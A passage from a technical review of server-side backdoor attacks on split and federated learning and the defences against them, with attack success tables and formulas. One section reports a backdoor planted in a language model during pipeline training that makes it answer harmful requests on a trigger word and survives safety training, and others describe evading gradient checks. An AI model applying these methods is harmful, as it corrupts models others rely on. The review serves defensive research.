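Later server-side attacks on split learning usually succeeded more than 75% of the time on CIFAR-10, where Tajalli and colleagues had mostly failed in 2023. Much of this work builds on an earlier privacy attack, which showed how far a server can steer a client with the gradients it returns.

### Feature-space hijacking

Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, tried to recover clients' private pictures from their intermediate activations. Their malicious server needs only unlabelled pictures of the same general kind, such as other people's faces if the clients hold faces. The attack requires no knowledge of the clients' layers or their training task.

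The server ignores the agreed task and trains three networks of its own. A pilot network turns the server's pictures into activations, and an inverse network learns to turn those activations back into pictures. A discriminator, D, learns to tell the pilot's activations from the client's. Its output is the probability that the activations came from the pilot. The server then calculates the client's loss from the discriminator:

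L = log(1 − D(f(x)))

If the discriminator D gives the client's activations f(x) a 10% probability of coming from the pilot, the loss is about −0.1, and at 90% it is about −2.3. The gradient therefore pushes the client's layers towards activations that D classifies as the pilot's. Once the client's activations are hard to tell apart from the pilot's, the server runs the inverse network on them and gets approximate copies of the client's pictures.

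In the experiments, the server could reconstruct MNIST digits accurately after about 1,000 training steps and faces after about 3,000. A deeper cut slowed the attack, but neither that nor using a different collection of faces as the server's data changed the final result much. Pasquini and colleagues say that withholding the labels does not stop the attack. In the U-shaped version, the server can send arbitrary values to the client's last layers, ignore the gradient that comes back, and send a forged gradient to the client's first layers.

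Feature-space hijacking gets around the later argument by Tajalli and colleagues that a server cannot reproduce a poisoned client's updates. The server specifies only what the activations should look like, and the client's own software computes the updates. But a backdoor's success also depends on how the client's layers process images containing the trigger, and an honest client never trains on such images.

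### SFI: a shadow model that knows the trigger

*Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) adapts hijacking to plant a backdoor, in an attack called SFI (steal, finetune and implant). The server has a small set of labelled pictures similar to the clients', and it adds the trigger and the target label to some of them.

1. **Steal.** The clients and the server train normally. After each client's turn, the server freezes its own layers and trains a shadow model, which is a substitute for the client's layers, on its own pictures. An auxiliary network helps the shadow model to give triggered pictures distinctive activations.
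2. **Finetune.** The server trains the shadow model and its own layers together, without the clients, until they classify ordinary pictures well and respond to the trigger.
3. **Implant.** The server freezes both and resumes training with the clients. It sends them gradients that combine the ordinary classification loss with the loss from a discriminator, which compares their activations with the shadow model's.

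Hijacking alone would overwrite what the clients' layers had learned, and the sudden loss of accuracy could expose the attack. Yu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the classification loss in the final stage.

They do not fully explain how clients learn to encode a trigger they never see. By the final stage, the server's layers already respond to the shadow model's activations for triggered pictures, so the clients' layers only need to produce similar activations. Matching the shadow model on clean pictures makes this likely if both have learned similar image filters, but does not guarantee it.

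The experiments used ten clients, a ResNet-18 network and a white square as the trigger. Yu and colleagues cut the network either before or after its first residual block, a group of layers with a shortcut around it. Each table entry gives clean accuracy without the attack, clean accuracy with it, and the attack success rate.

| Dataset | Cut before the first block | Cut after the first block |
|---|---|---|
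| MNIST | 99.3% → 95.8%; 88.5% | 99.1% → 94.3%; 92.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.2% → 89.9%; 95.5% | 92.6% → 87.5%; 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.7% → 91.6%; 86.8% | 93.9% → 88.2%; 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.4% → 52.8%; 89.5% | 56.1% → 51.4%; 91.2% |

For CIFAR-10, the server had 2,500 pictures, including 100 with the trigger, and the clients had 47,500. Attack success was higher at the deeper cut on all four datasets, the opposite of what Tajalli and colleagues had found. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra layers gave the client's part more capacity to encode the trigger. But both cuts are close to the start of the network, so the result does not show what would happen if clients held most of it.

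The averages also cover a wide range of results. When Yu and colleagues tried every pair of original and target classes on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate ranged from 52% to 99%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attack was less successful and less stable with non-IID data.

SFI lowered clean accuracy by three to six points. On MNIST at the deeper cut, the model made about six times as many errors as without the attack. Clients may not notice the drop during training, because in basic split learning they rely on the server to report the model's accuracy. A client could notice it by testing the finished network on its own data.

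Yu and colleagues call their server "semi-honest" because it appears to follow the procedure, but it deliberately sends altered gradients, so it is malicious in the sense used here.

### IBAS: replacing activations and labels

*IBAS* (Xi, Peng and Tang, 2025) drops the discriminator. The server trains a "parrot model" on clean public images to imitate the client's layers. It keeps its own layers fixed during this training, so the parrot has to produce activations compatible with them. The server then runs triggered images through the parrot and collects the resulting activations.

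When a client next sends a batch of activations, the server replaces a few of them with the parrot's triggered ones and changes their labels to the target class t. It calculates the loss for a batch of N examples from this mixture:

L = −(1 / N) · [ Σᵢ log pᵢ(t) + Σⱼ log pⱼ(yⱼ) ]

The first sum covers the replaced examples and the second covers the rest, whose correct labels are yⱼ. The probabilities p come from the server's layers. In the main tests, the server replaced one example in each batch of 32, so the other 31 terms still trained the network for its ordinary task.

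With a small patch as the trigger, the server's attack had a success rate of 96.92% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 86.22%, compared with an average of 87.20% without an attack. Poisoning the training data directly was only slightly more effective, with a success rate of 99.12% and clean accuracy of 86.23%, and it requires access to the clients' pictures, which a server normally lacks.

IBAS resembles Tajalli and colleagues' surrogate client attack, which failed in most of their tests. In both attacks, the server trains its layers on triggered activations from a substitute for the client. The main difference is probably how the substitute is trained. Half of the surrogate's training pictures carried the trigger, so it could have learned to encode the trigger differently from honest clients. IBAS's parrot trains only on clean pictures, as the clients do, so its response to a trigger should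 be closer to theirs.

A test of the parrot's depth supports this explanation. Against a client with three convolutional layers, the patch attack succeeded 14% of the time when the parrot had one convolutional layer and 94% when it had two. A subtler trigger, which slightly warps the picture, succeeded only about 2% of the time with two layers but worked with three.

Hiding the client's architecture offers little protection. Xi and colleagues had the server train parrots of increasing depth and watch the loss, which stopped falling once a parrot was as deep as the client's part. They also report success rates of nearly 90% when the server had only 2,000 public pictures.

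Xi and colleagues claim that existing gradient checks, such as SplitGuard, would struggle to detect IBAS because the server uses no discriminator and does not change the client's task midway. This is plausible, since most of the loss is genuine, but they ran no detection tests. They also name SplitSpy as a defence, but *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attack that evades SplitGuard.

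### Conflicting measurements of SFI

Xi and colleagues compared IBAS with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, using four triggers. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Attack | Patch | Wave pattern | Blended picture | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | 86.23%; 99.12% | 85.52%; 98.74% | 84.50%; 98.91% | 84.76%; 99.92% |
| Surrogate client | 80.40%; 11.91% | 81.72%; 17.55% | 80.79%; 14.60% | 65.28%; 2.62% |
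| Autoencoder | 10.49%; 92.42% | 11.12%; 56.31% | 12.37%; 44.97% | 12.85%; 80.29% |
| SFI | 38.74%; 83.80% | 39.46%; 86.44% | 56.85%; 89.93% | 10.00%; 100% |
| IBAS | 86.22%; 96.92% | 86.32%; 98.62% | 85.11%; 84.34% | 84.24%; 77.85% |

SFI's clean accuracy with the patch is 38.74% here, but Yu and colleagues reported 88.2% at their deeper cut. The difference matters because an attack that ruined the model's ordinary performance would be of little use. The next table compares the two set-ups. Its right-hand column lists Xi and colleagues' general experimental settings, as they do not give separate ones for SFI.

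| | Yu and colleagues | Xi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' pictures | 47,500 | 40,000 |
| Server's pictures | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Network | ResNet-18 | Modified ResNet-18 |
| Client's part | Up to the end of the first residual block | Three convolutional layers |
| Batch size | 250 | 32 |
| Clean accuracy without an attack | 93.9% | 87.20% |
| Clean accuracy under SFI | 88.2% | 38.74% |
| Attack success under SFI | 91.8% | 83.80% |

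The amount of data does not explain the gap. The server had four times as many pictures in the second set-up, and Yu and colleagues found that more pictures reduced the harm to clean accuracy. The cut is also an unlikely cause, because the first residual block of a standard ResNet-18 ends after the third convolutional layer. But the networks or their training must have differed in other ways, since accuracy without an attack differed by almost seven points.

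Batch size may have mattered more, because SFI's discriminator learns by comparing batches of activations, and Pasquini and colleagues expected larger batches to make this kind of training smoother. Xi and colleagues do not say whether they kept the original batch size, or whether they trained each of SFI's three stages as much as Yu and colleagues did.

Their results for the autoencoder also conflict with the original ones. Tajalli and colleagues found that it barely changed clean accuracy and seldom planted a backdoor. Xi and colleagues found that it reduced clean accuracy to between 10% and 13%, with an attack success rate of up to 92%. With ten equal classes, a model that gave the target class for every picture would have 10% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate, which is exactly SFI's result with warping. Some of these repeat experiments therefore seem to have broken the model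 instead of giving it a working backdoor.

The 38.74% figure is thus weak evidence about how well SFI can perform when properly tuned. It may still show that SFI is sensitive to its settings, which would be a drawback for an attacker who cannot test it on the real clients beforehand. Both groups measured attack success above 80% and disagree mainly about the harm to ordinary accuracy. Ranking SFI and IBAS would require an independent test of both on the same network.

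The results for IBAS are also inconsistent. For what appears to be the same network, cut and trigger, Xi and colleagues report an attack success rate of 96.92% in two tables and 86.92% in a third, all with a clean accuracy of 86.22%. One digit is probably a misprint. With the blended picture, the rate is 84.34% in two tables and 71.75% in another. With warping, it is 77.85% in two tables and 84.34% in another, the same figure given elsewhere for the blended picture. Even the lower figures indicate a working backdoor, but these inconsistencies make small differences between triggers unreliable.

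### Dullahan: changing the server's layers after training

As published, SFI and IBAS rely on a server that receives the clients' labels. *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) attacks the U-shaped version of split learning, in which clients keep their labels. The server follows the procedure throughout training but stores the activations it receives in the final pass over the data. It alters its own layers only after training ends.

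To learn how the client's layers encode the trigger, the server first trains a surrogate for them. It uses a discriminator, as in feature-space hijacking, but trains the surrogate to match the client's layers instead of the reverse, and the client receives only unmanipulated gradients. The server then compares the surrogate's activations for pictures with and without the trigger to find the values that change most.

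The server also lacks the target label, so it relies on clusters in the outputs of its own layers, which largely correspond to the classes. It finds the target class's cluster by running a few of its own labelled pictures through the surrogate and its own layers. It then retrains its layers to send activations that contain the trigger's values to the centre of that cluster and to keep its outputs for ordinary activations unchanged.

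Pu and colleagues tested this with a 4 × 4 white square on three types of network. The server had about a tenth of the original training set.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.2% | 90.4% | 75.4% |
| ResNeXt50 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 79.4% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 98.3% | 81.4% |

These are attack success rates, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.18 points. The attack worked even when the surrogate was not very accurate. When Pu and colleagues joined a surrogate to the rest of a trained ResNet50, the network classified only 55% of pictures correctly, compared with 81% with the client's real layers. But attack success on MNIST with ResNeXt50 varied from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on how many activation values the server used to represent the trigger.

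When the server did not know the client's architecture, attack success on CIFAR-10 was still around 70% to 75% for ResNet50 and ResNeXt50. It changed little whether the client held four, seven or ten layers of these networks. This is a harder test than the one Tajalli and colleagues ran, in which the attack on LeNet failed completely when the client held two convolutional layers.

*Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a 2025 survey of attacks on split learning, describes what seems to be an earlier version of this method as more effective than Yu and colleagues' first attack, published in 2023. The survey also emphasises that the server does not alter the gradients. Dullahan improves on SFI in stealth and clean accuracy, but its success rates on CIFAR-10 are lower than those Yu and colleagues report.

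Pu and colleagues claim that their attack is the first server-side backdoor attack on split learning without shared labels. Liu and colleagues also list SFI as such an attack, but Shabbir and colleagues classify it as an attack on basic split learning, which better fits SFI's published loss formulas.

Checking gradients cannot reveal Dullahan because the server sends genuine gradients. Pu and colleagues tried only one defence, adding random noise to the clients' training images. This lowered clean accuracy by about two to seven percentage points, while attack success stayed between 68% and 87%. They conclude that clients should examine the server's layers after training, but in ordinary split learning clients never receive those layers.

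### What remains of the 2023 finding

Split learning is not generally resistant to server-side backdoors, contrary to what Tajalli and colleagues concluded. SFI and Dullahan succeeded with less data, using a twentieth and a tenth of the training set, while the server in the 2023 experiments held between an eighth and a half. The argument that a server cannot copy a poisoned client's updates may still be correct, but none of the three attacks depends on copying them.

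All three attacks require data similar to the clients'. Researchers call this data public, but in each CIFAR-10 experiment they took it from the 50,000 training pictures and gave the rest to the clients, so the server's pictures matched the clients' as closely as possible. Pasquini and colleagues showed that hijacking can work with pictures from another source, but they were reconstructing images, not planting a backdoor. A server that helps hospitals train on rare scans might find no similar data, and the SFI, IBAS and Dullahan experiments do not measure how much the success rate would then fall.

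SFI and IBAS also require control of the loss that produces the clients' gradients. Dullahan does not, but it requires the server to be able to change its layers after training and have people use the altered version. A company that keeps running its half of the network for its clients could easily do this. If the clients instead used a copy of the server's layers received at the end of training, a later change on the server would have no effect.

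The evidence comes almost entirely from small images and simple classification tasks. It shows that these backdoors are feasible, but it is weaker evidence about the medical and financial systems that split learning is meant for.

### Split training of language models

Split learning is now also used to adapt large language models, which many organisations cannot run on their own computers. Liu and colleagues describe basic and U-shaped systems for this purpose. Clients have a strong reason to choose the U-shaped version, which lets them keep the labels to themselves. A language model learns to predict the next word, so the labels are the private text itself, shifted by one position.

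The server-side backdoors that Liu and colleagues list were all developed for image models. The closest experiment on a language model has no central server. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) studied pipeline training, in which each participant holds a few consecutive layers and passes activations to the next. The attacker holds layers in the middle and sees neither the users' text nor the model's answers, so its position is much like that of the server in U-shaped split learning.

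The participants adapted a public model with about one billion parameters to conversations about finance. Because the attacker knew the public model, it could train a private copy in advance to answer harmful requests when a trigger word was present, changing only the layers it would later control. During the joint training, it gradually added the resulting change to its real layers.

A separate model classified answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. The share of safe answers was 80% after training without an attack, but 6% when the trigger activated the backdoor. Performance on the financial conversations hardly changed. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked for more than 60% of the requests. When the attacker instead added the whole change at the start, safety training removed it.

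A public starting model makes the attacker's task easier. The attacker has the original parameters of the other layers, and light retraining usually changes them little, so it does not need a surrogate to guess how those layers behave. It also does not need data that resembles the clients' data. Here it used harmful requests while the others trained on finance. However, Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model, divided into four equal parts, and the attacker knew which layers it would receive. The attack remains untested from a central server, although a server would normally control more of the model than this attacker did.

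### Defences that still protect the server

Most work on split-learning defences still treats clients as the threat. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) describes backdoors in split learning as "typically launched by malicious clients" trying to corrupt the server's part of the model. *Pigeon-SL* (2025) relies on at least one honest client, so that the server can compare what different clients send.

In *SecureSplit*, Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026) consider clients that hold different information about the same people. One institution might know their incomes and another their repayment records, while the server has the labels. A malicious client alters its activations to plant a backdoor in the server's layers. To defend against this, the server combines all the clients' activations for each training example and transforms the result to make poisoned examples stand out. It then discards examples that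 lie too far from the median. The cut-off keeps at least half of the examples because Dou and colleagues assume that most of the training data is clean.

SecureSplit was tested on four image datasets against five attacks, all launched by clients, including one designed to get past its filter.

The assumption about clean data would also hold in IBAS, where only about 3% of the activations are poisoned, so a similar filter might detect some of the parrot's substitutes. But in SecureSplit the server runs the filter, so a malicious server could apply it correctly to everything the clients send and then insert its own activations.

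## 2022 to 2026: defences when the server or its data may be corrupted

Defences that run on the server can help an honest operator who has received poisoned data, but protection against a malicious server has to come from the clients, or from a proof or device that the operator cannot forge.

### Activation caps on an honest server

Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, designed a defence for the system that Li and colleagues had attacked, in which an honest server distils on poisoned synthetic data. It relies on earlier findings that a trigger tends to produce unusually large activations inside a backdoored network. The server sets an upper limit, or cap, for each neuron in certain layers. If v is the list of activations in layer l and zₗ is the list of caps, the layer passes on

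τₗ(v) = min(v, zₗ)

The server takes the minimum separately for each neuron. Suppose a neuron reaches at most 3 on ordinary pictures but 12 when the trigger is present. A cap of 3 leaves the neuron's response to ordinary pictures unchanged and removes three-quarters of its response to the trigger.

To choose the caps, the server minimises

H = Σₓ Σ_c [Ḡ_c(x) − G_c(x)]² + λ · Σₗ ‖zₗ‖

Here G_c(x) is the original model's score for class c on synthetic example x, and Ḡ_c(x) is the capped model's score. The squared differences keep the two models' scores close, the other term pushes the caps down, and λ sets the balance between them. The server adjusts only the caps, not the model's parameters, and Bi and Li found that fewer than five optimisation steps per round were enough.

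The server can fit the caps on possibly poisoned examples because H compares the capped model with the original and ignores the labels, so a false label cannot pull the caps towards the attacker's answer. However, the original model already favours the attacker's class on triggered pictures, so keeping its scores there helps preserve the backdoor. The method works only if the pressure to lower the caps outweighs this effect.

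The labels also affect the caps indirectly, because the server adjusts λ using accuracy measured against them, including the false ones. It raises λ when the caps have reduced accuracy on the synthetic data by less than a set limit, and lowers λ when the reduction is greater. If 18% of the examples have false labels, caps that removed the backdoor completely could appear to lower accuracy by 18 percentage points, and the server would then loosen them. Bi and Li set the limit at 10% and do not discuss this problem, although their results suggest that it did little harm.

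The table gives their results for clients that all used the same architecture. The attacker poisoned 20% of the synthetic pictures in every class except the target class.

| Test | Clean accuracy without caps | Accuracy lost with caps (points) | Attack success without caps | Attack success with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-silo, CIFAR-10, IID | 81.56% | 3.14 | 92.67% | 4.68% |
| Cross-silo, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 94.33% | 0.16 | 90.43% | 19.15% |
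| Cross-silo, CIFAR-100, IID | 37.90% | 4.70 | 88.99% | 8.34% |
| Cross-silo, CIFAR-100, non-IID | 60.65% | 4.60 | 81.61% | 2.47% |
| Cross-device, CIFAR-10, IID | 63.92% | 4.08 | 96.31% | 11.81% |
| Cross-device, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 88.26% | 1.75 | 92.90% | 19.67% |
| Cross-device, CIFAR-100, IID | 20.30% | 2.66 | 90.96% | 13.98% |
| Cross-device, CIFAR-100, non-IID | 53.06% | 2.45 | 89.24% | 8.91% |

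With mixed architectures, attack success was between 3% and 23% under the caps, compared with about 44% or more under each of the seven older defences. Accuracy always fell by less than five percentage points, but on IID CIFAR-100 data the model lost about one in eight of its correct answers. Bi and Li conclude that uneven client data makes little difference to the defence. That does not fit the CIFAR-10 results, where about a fifth of attacks still succeeded with non-IID data.

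The comparison with older defences is not fully controlled, because Bi and Li seem to have combined results from separate runs. In the cross-silo tests, their figures for the older defences are identical to those Li and colleagues published, but their figures for the undefended system differ. The gap between the caps and the other defences is probably too large to be explained by differences between runs.

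The caps worked less well against malicious clients. When two of ten clients planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 models, the caps reduced attack success from 60–97% to 22–41%. With no attack, they lowered accuracy by 1.48 points on IID data and 0.24 on non-IID data, so an operator could leave them on as a precaution.

The server sends clients the uncapped model throughout training and attaches the caps only at the end, so that malicious clients cannot adapt to them. The backdoor stays in the model's parameters, so anyone who later removes the caps could bring it back. The tests with poisoned synthetic data used only one kind of trigger, and no attacker tried to keep the activations within their normal range.

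A malicious server could leave the caps out or set them too high to matter, but the formula does not require the server to fit them. A federated client could fit caps to the finished model using its own pictures. These contain no triggers, so the squared differences would not include any responses to triggers that the fitting would try to preserve. Bi and Li did not try this, and a client with pictures from only a few classes might set caps that harm the model's answers on the other classes.

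### SplitGuard and deliberately wrong labels

Split-learning clients cannot cap layers they do not hold, but they can examine the gradients the server returns. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) proposed a test for feature-space hijacking, then the only known attack of its kind. An honest server's loss depends on the labels, whereas a hijacking server ignores them and computes its loss from a discriminator. The client can therefore tell the two apart by occasionally sending a batch with random labels and watching how the gradients change.

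If the server is training the agreed classifier, the wrong labels should produce longer gradients that point in a different direction. Call the gradients from these fake batches F and the ordinary ones R, and divide R at random into R₁ and R₂. Let θ(A, B) be the angle between the sums of two groups of gradients, in radians, and d(A, B) the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

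S = [θ(F, R) · d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) · d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)]

It then converts S into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, sig(7 · S). The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

Suppose the fake gradients differ from ordinary ones by 1.2 in angle and 0.5 in length, while the two ordinary groups differ from each other by only 0.2 and 0.1. Then S is about 0.97 and the score is above 0.99. If the server ignores labels, the fake gradients might also differ from the ordinary ones by only 0.2 and 0.1, which makes S 0 and the score 0.5.

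Erdoğan and colleagues tried several rules for deciding when to stop training. The fast rule raised an alarm at the first score below 0.9 after an early point in training. The voting rule averaged the scores in groups of five and raised an alarm if most of the averages were below 0.9. In 100 runs on each dataset, both rules detected every attack during the first pass over the data. The table shows how often they wrongly flagged an honest server and how far through the pass, on average, they detected an attack.

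| Dataset | False alarms, fast rule | Detection point, fast rule | False alarms, voting rule | Detection point, voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 12% | 11% | 65% |

False alarms were more common on the harder datasets because wrong labels have only a weak effect on a model that has learned little. Waiting longer reduces false alarms but gives the attacker more time. One pass over CIFAR-10 took 24.2 seconds with SplitGuard and 19.7 seconds without it, and clean accuracy did not consistently fall. The client discards its own updates from fake batches, so only the server's layers learn from the wrong labels.

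Erdoğan and colleagues tested a simpler way to detect a dishonest server, but it failed. The client trained a small classifier of its own on the outputs of its layers. They hoped this classifier would be less accurate if the server was training for something else. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy was 28.3% with an honest server and 28.9% with one that trained on random labels.

### SplitSpy and Gradients Scrutinizer

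A server can evade SplitGuard if it can recognise the fake examples and treat them differently. *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with an attack called SplitSpy. The malicious server also trains an honest classifier and uses it to find examples whose labels look wrong. It returns genuine gradients for those examples and hijacking gradients for the rest. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of faces, SplitGuard's scores for this server fell in the same range as its scores for an honest one.

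The same paper introduced a defence, Gradients Scrutinizer, which Xi and colleagues mistakenly called SplitSpy.

With Gradients Scrutinizer, the client sends no false labels and so gives the server nothing to recognise. It compares the gradients of every pair of examples in a batch, using the cosine between them. In honest training, two pictures of cats usually get more similar gradients than a cat and a ship. The client calculates the gap

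G = (average cosine for pairs with the same label) − (average cosine for pairs with different labels)

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the gap is 0.4. Under hijacking they might be 0.35 and 0.34, a gap of 0.01. The client also measures how far the two sets of cosines overlap and how smoothly their averages change over time, since training against a discriminator is less steady than training a classifier. It rescales all these measures so that higher values suggest honest training, multiplies them together and converts the product into a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.49 indicates an attack.

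Fu and colleagues chose these settings on Fashion-MNIST and kept them for MNIST, CIFAR-10, face images and ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The method detected the standard hijacking attack on all four at step 59, the earliest it could make a decision. It also detected SplitSpy and four attacks designed to evade it. It was less reliable with batches of 16 instead of 64, and on a version of MNIST with uneven classes.

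Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They reason that the expected gap must be zero under hijacking because the loss contains no labels. But a loss that ignores labels can still give pictures of cats and ships different gradients, because the pictures produce different activations.

### Gradient checks and backdoors

The experiments with SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer measured protection against data theft, not backdoors. Of these checks, only the later *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) included a server-side backdoor in its tests.

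They criticised the two older methods for relying on many settings that someone has to choose by hand. In SplitOut, the client first trains the whole network by itself for a short time, on about 1% of its data, and records the gradients for its own layers. These are its examples of honest training. It then checks the server's gradients with a standard technique called the local outlier factor:

LOF(p) = (average density around the neighbours of p) / (density around p)

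Density here means how closely other gradients are packed around a given gradient. A gradient in the middle of an even cluster has a factor near 1, while one far from its neighbours has a higher factor. The client raises an alarm if most of the latest gradients are outliers.

Erdoğan and colleagues report almost perfect detection and almost no false alarms. The client needs enough computing power to run the whole network briefly, which excludes some of the devices that split learning was designed for. Erdoğan and colleagues reply that many clients choose split learning to share data rather than to save computing power.

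The backdoor they tested seems to be the 2023 forerunner of SFI. In that attack, the server drops the classification task and trains the client's layers to match a shadow model that recognises the trigger. Its gradients therefore come from the same kind of loss as the privacy attack's. A check that detects one attack should detect the other, but more recent backdoors behave differently.

In SFI, the server combines the classification loss with a discriminator's loss. Some results suggest that clients could still notice this. SplitGuard detected every attack in which a data-stealing server averaged the two losses, and Gradients Scrutinizer detected attacks in which genuine gradients had a weight of 80%. Fu and colleagues explain that genuine gradients shrink as the classifier improves, so the discriminator's gradients come to dominate. But SFI starts with normal training, so a client that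 stopped checking after the first pass could miss the attack, and SplitOut's examples of honest gradients might be out of date by the time the attack began.

IBAS would probably be harder to detect. Its server replaces one example in each batch of 32 and trains honestly on the others, so it would react to SplitGuard's wrong labels much as an honest server does. Averages over all pairs of examples would also change little, because only 31 of the 496 pairs in a batch (about 6%) include the replaced example. Xi and colleagues found that the attack still worked with one replacement in 128, where the share would be below 2%.

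A client might do better by checking each gradient separately. The server calculates the gradient for the replaced example from different activations and a different label, so that gradient may not fit the client's own picture. Neither Xi and colleagues nor the developers of the three checks describe such a test. Even a perfect gradient check would miss Dullahan, which uses only genuine gradients.

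Shabbir and colleagues point out that methods based on distances and correlations become less reliable as gradients grow longer, so larger models may cause further problems. Clients can also add noise to the gradients they receive, but Erdoğan and colleagues cite earlier work in which noise only delayed hijacking. They suggest the delay could at least give SplitGuard more time to detect the attack.

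### Removing a backdoor on the client

Federated clients receive the whole model, so they can try to clean it without the server's help. Since an accuracy test would not expose a backdoor, they have to change the model or search it for a trigger.

Bi and Li rejected many general backdoor defences because they require clean, real examples, which a federated server does not have. Each client does have such examples and can use them for pruning, which removes neurons that the client's own data seldom activates. Pruning by the server only moderately weakened the backdoor from poisoned synthetic data, but a client can choose how many neurons to remove and does not have to trust the server to remove them.

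The main difficulty with pruning is that a neuron for a rare class looks much like a neuron for a trigger, since both are usually inactive. If 1% of a hospital's patients have a certain disease and the hospital uses 200 scans for pruning, there is a 13% chance that none of the scans shows the disease. A hospital that specialises in something else may have no such scans at all, and pruning could then destroy what other hospitals contributed to the model.

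Fine-tuning, or training the finished model further on local data, has a similar drawback, since it can make the model forget classes missing from the client's data. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, 100 steps of fine-tuning removed most of a backdoor from a medical language model, but the watermark of Tekgul and colleagues survived far more training. A client also cannot tell when to stop, because it can measure the accuracy it has lost but cannot measure the attack's success without knowing the trigger.

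Trigger search tries to solve this problem by reconstructing the trigger. A well-known method is Neural Cleanse, from 2019. For each class t, the client looks for a small patch that makes the model assign every picture to t. If m marks the patch's position, p is its pattern and F is the model, the client minimises

average loss of F((1 − m) · x + m · p) against class t + λ · (size of m)

Making a clean model classify every picture as a cat usually takes a large patch. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model may have a backdoor for that class. The client can then train the model on pictures that contain the patch but have correct labels.

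Trigger search requires no poisoned examples, but the client has to run a separate search for every class, which means 100 searches for CIFAR-100. Bi and Li considered this too slow to repeat in every training round. A client that only checks the finished model needs to do it once, which a hospital could manage more easily than a phone. The method is less suited to triggers that blend another picture into the whole image or warp it slightly, because these do not depend on a small patch. Text has no pixels to adjust, so searching for a trigger phrase requires a different method.

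In split learning, the client can prune or retrain only its own layers, but much of the backdoor may be in the server's layers. To search the whole network for a trigger, the client needs the server to return gradients from its layers, and a malicious server could return false ones. Clients that receive a full copy of the network at the end of training do not have these problems.

### Proof that the server followed the procedure

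Instead of looking for signs of a backdoor, clients could require evidence that the server did what it promised. Encryption alone does not supply this evidence. Homomorphic encryption, for example, allows a server to calculate with encrypted numbers without reading them. If E encrypts and D decrypts, a scheme that supports addition satisfies

D(E(x) + E(b)) = x + b

A malicious server that can encrypt a value of its own can add it to the sum of the clients' updates without knowing that sum. Shabbir and colleagues note in their classification that protective methods such as encryption often assume a server that is curious but follows the procedure. They also warn that these methods can require too much computation for small devices.

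In verifiable computation, the server first publishes a commitment to its data or model, a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them. It later provides a cryptographic proof that its result came from running an agreed program on those contents. With a zero-knowledge proof, clients can check the result without seeing the private inputs.

For federated averaging, the server would prove that the new global model is the correct weighted average of the updates it received. This would prevent the server from adding neurons to the model, as in DABS, or altering the final version, as in the attack by Zhu and colleagues. Clients would also need to sign their updates. Otherwise the server could invent a client with a poisoned update and still calculate the average correctly. A proof of correct averaging would not stop a real client from sending a poisoned update.

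The statement to prove is simpler in split learning, because each client already knows its own activations and labels. The server would have to prove that it computed the returned gradient from those values, the agreed loss and the server layers it had committed to. This would rule out SFI's extra loss and IBAS's substituted activations. However, the server would need a new proof for every batch, which means 1,250 proofs per pass over the data with the 40,000 client pictures and batches of 32 used for IBAS.

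In Dullahan, the server trains honestly and alters its layers afterwards, so the training proofs would all be valid. To defend against this, clients would have to receive the final version of those layers themselves or, for each later prediction, require a proof that the server had used the committed version.

Secure hardware offers another way to verify the calculation. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program out of the operator's reach and signs a statement identifying the program. Clients can check this statement against the program they agreed to. This usually takes much less computation than a mathematical proof, because the processor does the ordinary calculation instead of constructing a proof of it. However, clients have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way to break the chip's protection.

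### A valid proof over a poisoned dataset

Both kinds of evidence concern the calculation, not the quality of the data. Consider a server with 10,000 synthetic pictures, of which 1,800 have a trigger and the false label "plane". Before training, it publishes a commitment C to this dataset, D. In every round it proves that D matches C and that

w′ = T(w, w₁, …, wₘ, D, s)

Here T is the agreed distillation program, w is the averaged model, w₁ to wₘ are the client models that act as teachers, and w′ is the result. The agreed random seed s prevents the server from trying many random data orders and choosing among them.

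Suppose the client models have inherited the backdoor from the server's starting model and, for a triggered picture of a cat, give "plane" an average probability of 90%. With the settings that Li and colleagues used, distillation then moves the student model's probability for "plane" towards 92%.

Training the student this way strengthens the backdoor, but the server has followed the program exactly, so its proof is valid. If the server corrected the label to "cat", the result would no longer match T and the proof would fail.

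Secure hardware would lead to the same outcome. It would run T correctly and sign a truthful statement about a poisoned calculation.

The server could also prove that D had passed a test, such as an agreed classifier accepting 99% of the labels. The guarantee would then depend on how good the classifier was and who trained it. A classifier from the same corrupted supplier might accept every false label.

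The proof is still useful because the server cannot swap D for another dataset halfway through training or edit the model after distillation. If someone later discovers the backdoor, an auditor can request D, check it against C and look for the poisoned pictures. A malicious server could no longer write arbitrary parameters and would have to hide the backdoor in data or a starting model chosen before training, much like an outside supplier of poisoned inputs.

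### Controlling what enters the server

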